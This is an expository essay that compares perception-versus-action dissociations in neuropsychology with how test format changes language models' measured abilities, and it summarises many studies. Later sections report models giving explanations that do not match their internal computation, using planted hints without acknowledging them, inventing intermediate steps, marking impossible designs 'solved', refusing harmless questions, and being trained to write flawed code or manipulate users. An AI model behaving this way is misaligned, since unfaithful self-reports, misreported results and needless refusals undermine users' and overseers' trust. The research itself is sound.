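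If telling the shapes apart were a harder use of the same ability, R.V. should have found it at least as difficult as grasping them. Her results are therefore good evidence against that explanation of D.F.'s case. They don't show that R.V.'s perception was normal, because a single healthy person for comparison gives no standard deviation for calculating whether 80% or 90% counts as a deficit. Her scan also showed some damage to the left primary visual cortex, which supplies both streams.

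### Looking straight at the target

*Two Visual Pathways in Primates Based on Sampling of Space* notes that in almost all studies of optic ataxia, patients do relatively well with things they look at directly, and their reaching errors grow as the target moves away from the centre of gaze. Some studies find that perception also suffers in peripheral vision. The review concludes that the dorsal stream has a more limited role in guiding movement than Milner and Goodale proposed.

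D.F. also has trouble pointing at things she is not looking at, so she and these patients do not show opposite deficits on that test. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, suggested that such movements may need the ventral stream, or that D.F.'s parietal damage may have given her optic ataxia as well. The later finding that she makes these errors with both hands and on both sides fits the second explanation better.

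R.V. is a partial exception to the rule about central vision, because she was apparently free to look directly at the shapes and still gripped them badly. Placing two fingers on an irregular outline may be harder than pointing at a dot.

She and D.F. also did the same tests with the same objects, so comparing them is more useful than comparing patients from separate studies. Hesse and colleagues, for example, compared D.F.'s pointing with that of healthy women and relied on earlier reports for how people with optic ataxia behave. Differences between studies in the targets, or in where people had to look, could create an apparent contrast between patients or hide a real one. The opposite results with the twelve shapes are still a double dissociation in behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about anatomy because one of the two patients has damage in both places.

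### Discs among circles

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale built a version with solid discs that people could pick up. *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1995 procedure. Two discs lay side by side, one in each kind of surround. Half the participants picked up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different, and the other half did the reverse. Each reach therefore provided both a report, through the choice of disc, and a measurement of grip.

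People's choices followed the illusion, while their grip stayed closer to the disc's real size. Their grip was not immune to the illusion, although researchers have often cited the experiment as proof that grasping is. The surround changed people's grip by about 1.6 mm, which *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* puts at about 65% of the effect on perception.

Even the remaining gap between perception and grip may come from the design. People compared two discs, each in a misleading surround, when judging them, but dealt with only one when grasping. Later experiments showed that comparing the two discs directly makes the illusion about 50% larger than the sum of its effects on each disc alone. If the 1.6 mm effect on grip is 65% of the perceptual effect, the perceptual effect was about 2.5 mm. Dividing that by 1.5 to remove the increase from direct comparison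 gives about 1.6 mm, the same as for grip.

### Putting grip and estimate on one scale

Many later studies replaced the choice between discs with manual estimation. This creates another problem, because grip and estimate respond differently to real size. When a disc grows by 1 mm, people open their hands a little less than 1 mm wider to grasp it, but they may widen their estimate by 1.6 mm. An illusory millimetre should be exaggerated in the same way. To compare the tasks, researchers have to divide each illusion effect by the slope of that task's responses against real size:

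corrected illusion = raw effect / slope

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, provide numbers for an example. People opened their hands to 69.12 mm for a disc among small circles and 67.97 mm for one among large circles, a raw effect of 1.15 mm. The slope for grasping was 0.92, so the corrected illusion is

1.15 / 0.92 = 1.25 mm

The surround changed people's grip as much as a real difference of 1.25 mm would have. The slopes below and the first raw effect were measured. The other raw effects are what the illusion would produce if it were exactly as strong in those tasks.

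| Task | Slope | Raw effect | Corrected illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the disc | 0.92 | 1.15 mm | 1.25 mm |
| Pick a matching circle from a printed series | 1.19 | 1.49 mm | 1.25 mm |
| Manual estimate, hand in view | 1.41 | 1.76 mm | 1.25 mm |
| Manual estimate, view blocked | 1.60 | 2.00 mm | 1.25 mm |

A researcher who compared 2.00 mm with 1.15 mm would conclude that the illusion affects perception nearly twice as much as action, although in this example it affects them equally.

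Some defenders of the two-streams account have been sceptical of the correction. The best argument for it is that different kinds of perceptual report give inconsistent results without it. Picking a matching circle and making a manual estimate both count as perception, but their raw illusion effects differed significantly in five of six comparisons. When the effects were divided by the slopes, they differed significantly in two.

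### Four laboratories and 144 people

Kopiske and colleagues tested 36 people in each of four laboratories in Italy, Scotland and Germany. Reviewers, at least one of them a strong advocate of the two-streams account, had approved the design before anyone collected data. The illusion clearly affected grasping. After correction, only one of nine comparisons between grasping and a perceptual task showed a significant difference, and that difference was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

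Goodale's group had suggested that earlier effects on grip arose because people treat the circles as obstacles. In the usual display, the large circles lie about a finger's width from the disc, so the fingers fit into the gap. The small circles lie closer, so people might open the hand wide enough to clear the whole ring. This wider grip would look like an effect of the illusion but would not depend on perceived size.

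To test whether people were avoiding the circles as obstacles, Kopiske and colleagues added displays with small circles far from the disc and large circles close to it. People should have opened their hands wider for the large, close circles if they were avoiding obstacles, and wider for the small, distant ones if the illusion was responsible. The average grip was 68.53 mm with the small, distant circles and 68.03 mm with the large, close ones. This difference of half a millimetre is very small, but it was statistically reliable with 144 people and was in the direction expected from the illusion.

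They also chose two discs for each person that looked equal in their different surrounds. The disc among large circles was actually 3.9% larger on average, so grips based on real size should have differed accordingly. After correction, people's grips differed by only 1.0%. The discs had been matched slightly imperfectly, and when people picked circles to match each disc, their choices showed that they saw the larger one as about 1% larger. Grip therefore followed perceived size almost exactly.

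People who showed a stronger illusion when judging the discs also tended to show a stronger one in their grip. This relationship was significant in five of nine comparisons, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.30. These correlations are weak, but grip varies so much from trial to trial that even a single shared representation of size could not have produced strong ones.

### One display or two

Robert Whitwell and Goodale replied that only two displays side by side, as in 1995, can test the theory. Kopiske's group had shown one at a time. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) point out in their answer, *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, that Goodale's group had itself used single displays in 2001 and called the results "compelling evidence" that the illusion does not affect grip. They say Whitwell and Goodale now accept that the illusion in a single display affects grasping as much as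 perception, and that obstacles do not explain the effect on grasping.

Defenders of the two-streams account preferred the evidence from Haffenden and Goodale's 1998 paper, *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception*, in which people either grasped one disc of a pair or manually estimated its size. Both tasks involved a single disc, which avoided comparing a judgement about two discs with a grasp of one. Even after correction for slope, the illusion affected estimates much more than grip.

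But the corrected effect on estimates was about 4.7 mm, while the same study found an effect of only 2.4 mm when people matched the two discs by eye. The matching effect should have been the larger of the two, because matching involved a direct comparison. The two perceptual measures differed from each other more than matching differed from grip. Until someone explains why the effect on estimates was so large, it is poor evidence of a division between perception and action.

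Whitwell and colleagues' 2023 experiment is a better defence. They used two displays again and tracked the eyes of 24 people, to test the suggestion that people look back and forth between the discs when they judge but only at the target when they grasp. The illusion affected judgements and manual estimates but had little effect on grip, and where people looked did not explain the difference. This makes an explanation based on attention less likely, although eye movements are only a rough guide to attention because a person can attend to something without looking at it.

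It remains unclear why grasping would resist the illusion only when a second display is present. Whitwell and colleagues suggest that two displays form a larger pattern, which the perceptual system uses to interpret whole scenes. Kopiske and colleagues object that the surround misleads people about a disc's size with one display or two, and that this was the theory's original reason for expecting grasping to be immune.

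### Other illusions

The Ebbinghaus illusion may be a special case. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used a different size illusion, which changed people's judgements by about 10% but had no effect on their grasping. They propose that people grasp an object by moving each digit to a position on its edge, without using the object's size. Most size illusions do not change where those positions appear to be, but the Ebbinghaus illusion does. This would explain why experiments with different illusions disagree, without requiring a separate visual system for action. Two of the same researchers, Smeets and Brenner, had already argued in *10 Years of Illusions* (2006) that the 1995 experiment was not firm support for the two-streams account.

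In the Ponzo illusion, converging lines make one of two objects look larger. Some experiments use pairs in which the object that looks larger is actually smaller. According to *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping*, people often judge such pairs wrongly but still open their fingers wider for the object that is actually larger.

This shows that the illusion affects grip less than judgement, but not that it has no effect on grip. Suppose one object is 1 mm wider than another, but the illusion makes it look 2 mm narrower than it is. People will judge it to be the narrower one. If the illusion reduced their grip by the equivalent of only half a millimetre, they would still open their hand wider for it.

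Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, describes an experiment on perceived depth rather than size. People looked at a hollow mask that appeared to be an ordinary face bulging towards them. They drew the position of a small magnet attached to the mask where it appeared to be, but when they tried to flick the magnet off, they reached to its real distance. Their goggles went dark as soon as the hand moved, so they could not have corrected the movement by watching it.

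### A baseball, a rubber ball and a marble

Grasping also depends on sensing where one's fingers are and how large one's hand is. Bruno and Uccelli (2024) argue in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* that this debate has neglected these other senses. They used the Uznadze illusion, in which an object seems smaller after a larger one and larger after a smaller one.

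Ten people, including the two researchers, first saw or felt a baseball, a rubber ball or a marble, either straight ahead or to the right. They then looked at a rubber ball in front of them and grasped it with the right hand. While still holding it, with their view blocked, they showed its size with the left hand.

| First ball | Effect on grip | Effect on the size they showed |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, straight ahead | Usual illusion | Usual illusion |
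| Seen, to the side | None | None |
| Felt, straight ahead | None | Usual illusion |
| Felt, to the side | Reversed | Usual illusion |

Someone who ran only the third condition would report that action is immune to the illusion, the opposite of what they would report from the first alone. The reversal was unexpected, so Bruno and Uccelli repeated the two touch conditions with ten more people and got much the same results.

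They suggest that handling a large ball makes the brain represent the hand as smaller than it is, so the person opens the fingers wider for the next object. They did not test this by changing the representation of the hand directly. For the left-hand estimates, people also compared a ball they could feel with a gap they could feel, so the estimates are a weak test of visual perception. The experiment does show that a difference between grip and estimate can appear or disappear depending on the conditions, so such a difference is not enough to show that there are two visual systems.

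### The present standing of the account

Henke separates two claims that people in the debate usually treat as one. The first is that perception and action use different representations of the same object. The second is that separate systems produce those representations. He thinks the illusion experiments strongly support the first claim but only moderately support the second, since one system could produce both representations. He argues that a single repeatable difference between perception and action is enough for the first claim, however small the difference and whatever the illusion.

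That is true only of differences that remain once both responses are on the same scale. The philosopher Thor Grünbaum objects more broadly that judgement and grasping might start from one representation and process it differently. Henke replies that this would require a separate correction for every combination of illusion and movement. Smeets and colleagues' proposal weakens the reply a little, because a single process, moving the digits to positions, would cover many of the size illusions. The proposal does not obviously apply to the distance of a hollow mask.

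The critics reject different claims. Kopiske and colleagues reject the claim that the Ebbinghaus illusion does not affect grasping, and their evidence on single displays is by far the strongest in this debate. Hesse and colleagues reject the claim that an intact dorsal stream explains D.F.'s abilities. *Modal and amodal cognition* doubts that perception and action use fundamentally different representations. Another supposed difference between the two concerns Weber's law, the rule that the smallest difference in size people can notice grows in proportion to the size of the objects. Several studies had found that grasping does not follow this rule, but a reassessment cited in the paper concluded that it does once the analyses are corrected.

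Whitwell and colleagues, by contrast, still hold that perception and action rely on distinct visual representations. Milner also keeps the division between the streams but gives much more weight to the interaction between them. In one experiment he cites, D.F. had to pick up transparent discs by putting her fingers through holes in them. With three holes, she could adjust neither the opening of her hand nor its angle, and with two she got only the angle right. Yet she could scale her grip to the distance between two separate objects. Milner infers from this, as he does from the T and the cross, that the dorsal stream needs help from the ventral stream. The dorsal stream also contributes to some kinds of three-dimensional perception.

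The evidence best supports relative specialisation, in which the ventral stream matters more for recognising and judging objects, the dorsal stream more for guiding movement, and most ordinary actions use both. The impairments of R.V. and D.F. are hard to explain without such a difference. The stronger claim, that healthy people grasp objects using an accurate measurement of size that is unaffected by how large the objects look to them, has failed its largest test.

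## How the test format changes what language models appear able to do

A language model, a program trained to predict text, can score very differently on two tests that seem to measure the same ability. Either the harder test requires something extra or the easier one contains clues to the answer. The two tests can therefore be as hard to compare as grip and manual estimation are in people.

### Two ways to test a model's grammar

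A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, or they can type in a question, called a prompt, and see what the model writes.

Take the sentences "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The first four words are the same in both, so they cancel out and only the last word matters. Suppose a model gives "chair" a probability of 0.02 at that point and "chairs" 0.0004. The ratio is

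0.02 / 0.0004 = 50

The model makes the grammatical sentence 50 times as probable as the other, so it passes.

A researcher can ask a language model to judge which of two numbered sentences is more grammatical, then compare the probabilities it gives to the answers "1" and "2". Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 60% whichever sentence comes first. It will be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it will score 50%, which is chance. A researcher who used only this test would conclude that the model could not tell the sentences apart.

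The difference between the two tests resembles the difference between completing a word stem with whatever comes to mind and using the same stem to recall a word from a list. Both tests of the model use the same material, but one also requires it to interpret a question and connect its answer to a number.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared tests in four domains.

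| Domain | Greater demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Judge which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability directly |
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one |

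Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The models generally scored lower on the tests with greater demands. The gap tended to be largest in the smallest models, and this pattern was statistically reliable in every domain except the problems with a tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models may therefore have been present in smaller ones that failed the test because of its added demands.

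In one family of models, however, the gap hardly changed with size, and some models stayed near chance on the grammar question at every size tested. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each question about language.

Lowering a test's demands doesn't always make it fairer. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, and the right one is $1.50. The smallest models slightly favoured right answers over tempting ones, but they would mostly have written something else if left to answer freely. Because the test compared only two answers, it credited them with problems they could not have solved.

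The direct method needs access to a model's probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not use it on commercial models that do not provide them. For those models, researchers mostly have to compare one prompt with another.

### Which demands are unfair?

People readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, for instance by memorising the answers. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers are much less willing to consider that a model can fail despite having the ability. They count a task demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. If that ability is sensitivity to grammar, having to judge sentences in answer to a question meets both conditions.

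Comparisons between language models and people are unfair when the two face different demands. In one study, people did better than models at choosing the right verb form in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even with deeper nesting.

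A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Models could solve puzzles based on alphabetical order, such as changing MNO in the same way that ABC was changed to ABE, but they did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf accept that people also have to keep track of positions, but think this may hinder people less than it hinders models.

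This defence could excuse almost any failure, which is the problem Rickard and Grafman found with the label "procedural", so it needs independent evidence. Researchers could test the counting on its own, or supply the positions and see whether performance on the analogies improves. If supplying the positions doesn't help, counting was not the obstacle.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it can do before answering. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, often called thinking or reasoning, and developers can set how much of this a model does. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that instead repeats an internal calculation. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, though nothing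 else had changed.

### Impossible beams

The models in Hu and Frank's study are now old, but many of the largest current models still have such difficulties. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 recent models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning turbine discs. Some of the problems were impossible because the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would burst the disc. The models had to calculate several quantities and mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

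Anthropic's Opus 5 marked 21 of 40 impossible designs as solved, but it rejected all 40 when Yang and Wang asked only whether each load or speed was possible. This question hints that something may be wrong, but a model that merely reacted to the hint would also have rejected sound designs, and Opus 5 rejected none of the 40 sound designs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern with beams.

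Opus 5 showed the reverse of H.M.'s and D.F.'s pattern: it could answer a direct question correctly but did not act on that answer when the question was part of a larger task. In ten of the 21 accepted designs, its reply stated that the load or speed was beyond the limit but still gave the status as "solved".

One possible explanation was that a single status had to cover several quantities, some of which were still valid. Giving each quantity its own status raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 14 out of 20 on one set of beams. The change did not consistently help on new designs, and it made Opus 5 slightly worse at rejecting impossible turbine discs. Yang and Wang also predicted that Opus 5 would reject fewer impossible beams when doing so meant losing more valid answers. It rejected more, so that explanation is probably wrong for this model.

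Some newer models did not have the problem. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main and finest-grained tests. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, accepted 2 and gave no answer to the other 15, in 10 cases because it ran out of time after 45 minutes. Its low score is therefore poor evidence that it can't recognise an impossible beam.

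### The Tower of Hanoi again

In 2025 the Tower of Hanoi, the disc-moving puzzle that H.M. only appeared to have learned, started an argument about whether language models can reason.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzle approached the size at which they failed. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no difference, so they apparently had trouble carrying out the steps rather than discovering them.

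In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test measured how much text the models could write. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc, and each move takes about ten tokens to write, but the models could write at most 64,000 tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
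| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

To write out every move for 15 discs, a model would need about five times the space it had. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a program that would print the solution. The program can be very short because it solves each stack by calling itself on the stack one disc smaller. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely.

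The objection about length holds for puzzles with 13 discs or more, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed all sizes above 12. It doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where a model could have written the whole list of moves 25 times within the output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a limit of only 30,000 tokens for complete solutions and found that it never cut a model off.

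Lawsen now accepts that the failures come well before the models reach their output limit. He suggests that models stop early to avoid a long answer, and cites one that wrote that it was doing this. But a list of moves that stops early should be correct up to that point, and Shojaee and colleagues found that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

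Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. It still struggled at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they started to fail at four discs, often moving back and forth without making progress.

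Models may also fail at long sequences because they make occasional slips. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without an error about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Its score drops steeply on longer sequences even though it is no worse at any single move.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the results well, though. If the first error comes around move 40 on average, the model gets about 2.5% of moves wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also made its first error earlier with 12 discs than with ten. Its error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, even for the opening moves.

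Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the puzzles had no solution, is entirely correct. Shojaee and colleagues had also used a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a small boat and some may not be left together. It can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the models received zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller versions and point out that the models already failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so puzzles with longer solutions were not necessarily harder.

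The program and the list of moves test different claims, as choosing and sorting objects did with E.P. A model that writes the program has the general method in some usable form, but it may be reproducing a program that is common in textbooks and on the web. A correct list of 255 moves would show that the model can follow the method without losing its place.

### A million correct moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate request to a model for each move and passed the resulting position on to the next request. For every move, the system collected answers until one was a fixed number of votes, *k*, ahead of all others. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, and the model gives the right one with probability *p*, the chance that the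 right answer wins is

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Suppose *p* is 0.99. Without voting, the system would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. With a lead of three votes, it makes about one error per million moves and completes the puzzle about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it makes about one error per 100 million moves and succeeds about 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a position usually leads the model to the same wrong move, voting will confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues therefore also discarded answers with warning signs, such as incorrect formatting.

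The researchers found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough. The puzzle was as long as before, but no single request required the model to keep track of a long list. The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, so their result shows what a system built around a model can do, but not whether the model would have divided it this way on its own.

Later models have got further without such a system. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed that level, although it was the best of the six at a different puzzle about logical formulas. The checking program rejected any answer in the wrong format, so a misplaced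 bracket would have counted as a failure to solve the puzzle. These models are now at least a generation behind the leading ones, so their failures are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would perform.

### Right once and right every time

A test format can also make a model look better than it is. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often 18 models were right every time. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

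Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that four tries would all be right. If five of the six answers are right, only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers contain no error. The model then scores 83% on single tries but only 33% for getting all four tries right. To pass a whole family of four questions, it has to be right on four tries at each question, or 16 times in total.

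| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models with the highest consistency scores averaged 86% on that measure, yet each solved every family at least once in 16 tries. A researcher who reported only whether a model ever solved each family would have given all five models a perfect score.

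If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 49% of families (0.956 to the 16th power). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on certain questions, though not on whole families. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four questions. A model that could not count objects at all should have failed all four versions of a counting question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and had little trouble with the other three. Something about that variant was hard for models, though Kelly and colleagues had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

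Another kind of error resembles what E.P. did with memorised sentences. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed a crucial condition. On the original riddle, the model would have appeared to reason its way to the answer.

The scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The comparison with people is also less strict than it seems. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person answered a question only once, and the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could solve. If errors were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right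 only about 21% of the time. People's errors may not be random, but nobody gave people the test that the models took. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a claim that models are less consistent than people would require giving both the same test.

### Changing the prompt, the tools and the effort

A single score can overstate or understate a model's ability, so evaluators increasingly run the same questions under several conditions. The table gives some results from Yang and Wang and from Kelly and colleagues.

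| What changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rule about when to decline | Opus 5 | Rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams | Rejected 10 of 20 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Opus 4.8 | Rejected 5 of 18 impossible turbine discs | Rejected all 18 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Haiku 5.5 | Rejected no sound beams | Rejected 16 of 20 sound beams |
| Python programming tool | Opus 5 | Accepted most impossible designs | No detectable change |
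| More reasoning | Gemini 4 Carbon | Passed 63.1% of families | Passed 80.5% |
| More reasoning | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Passed 35.3% of families | Passed 67.6% |

Haiku 5.5's result shows why evaluators need to include solvable problems. If Yang and Wang had used only impossible beams, the penalty would have looked like a pure improvement. The Python result shows that tools don't always help. Opus 5's programs often printed a limit below the stated load, but the model still marked the problem "solved".

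The rules for counting failures also affect the ranking. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to answer harmless questions. They counted refusals as failures, and it passed 63.0% of families. It would have passed 67.4% if they had counted refusals as correct. Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense for someone who needs an answer every time, but a refusal does not show that the model could not have answered correctly.

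A success shows that a model can do a task under at least one set of conditions, but a failure does not show that it cannot do the task under others. A model can also fail by chance. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A model that fails all 25 could still have a success rate of up to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A different prompt, more reasoning or a system like Meyerson and colleagues' could also raise the rate.

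Which score matters depends on the decision. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could ever help someone do something dangerous should allow many attempts and treat one success as enough to show that it could. When deciding whether a model can read medicine labels without supervision, the evaluator should count even one failure against it.

A failure is more informative if it persists when the test conditions change. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, so its earlier failures there were mostly due to too little computation. On questions about pictures, consistency rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so lack of reasoning is unlikely to be the main obstacle there. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, describing them in words instead would help to show whether it had trouble seeing them or counting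 them.

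## Language models that calculate correctly and misdescribe how

A model can pass a test and then give a false account of how it did so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described a different method.

### Tracing a sum

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each made of many simple units that exchange numbers called activations. Most units respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one at a time reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the units with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

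For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They kept the strongest links and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by suppressing or swapping features in that model and checking whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

For 36 + 59, the diagram has two main paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other determines the last digit. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

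Neither path alone determines the answer. The estimate allows several answers in the nineties, and the last digit allows 85, 95 or 105. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The same table entry is active in other settings, such as when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

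This confirms that the entry sets the last digit, but it doesn't rule out the schoolbook method, because 9 + 9 also carries a one. Swapping in an entry for 1 + 2 would be a better test. A model using the schoolbook method would then answer 83 instead of 95, while one that relied on an estimate near 92 would answer 93.

The evidence that the model doesn't carry therefore comes mainly from the diagram, which could be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The second network imitates the first imperfectly. The method also takes for granted how the model moves information between words, without explaining it.

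Studies of other models suggest that the schoolbook explanation is less wrong for some models than for others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B adds with several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together point to one answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for separate digit positions, which is closer to what schools teach, and notes that there is still no unified account of how models do arithmetic.

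### The schoolbook answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered correctly. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They also traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made the model switch to carrying.

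The reply is partly right, since the model did look up 6 + 9. The diagram does not show carrying or a separate sum of the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and people who explain a sum like this usually describe carrying. It learns to add separately, as training adjusts its internal numbers to make correct answers more likely. Neither process requires the explanation to match the steps the model uses to add.

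The question was also ambiguous. A person who sees at a glance that the sum is 95 might answer "how did you get that?" with working that proves it. The model's reply is correct as working and false only as a description of what happened inside the model. This was also only one exchange about one sum.

Other evidence also suggests that models' accounts of their reasoning can be inaccurate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a model worked backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it.

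### Tendencies that models describe correctly

Copying human explanations helps a model less when it is asked about a habit that researchers have only just trained into it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways but not to describe the behaviour, and the models could still describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

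| What the model learned to do | Accurate self-descriptions |
|---|---|
| Prefer a gamble to a smaller certain reward | 100% |
| Write code with security flaws | 82% to 85% |
| Get a person to say a secret word | 56% to 72% |

Some of the questions were easy, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, which it could get right half the time by guessing. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations produced nearly the same self-descriptions as the training. So a general push towards risk could make both the gamble and the word "risk" more likely, without the model having any information about its own choices.

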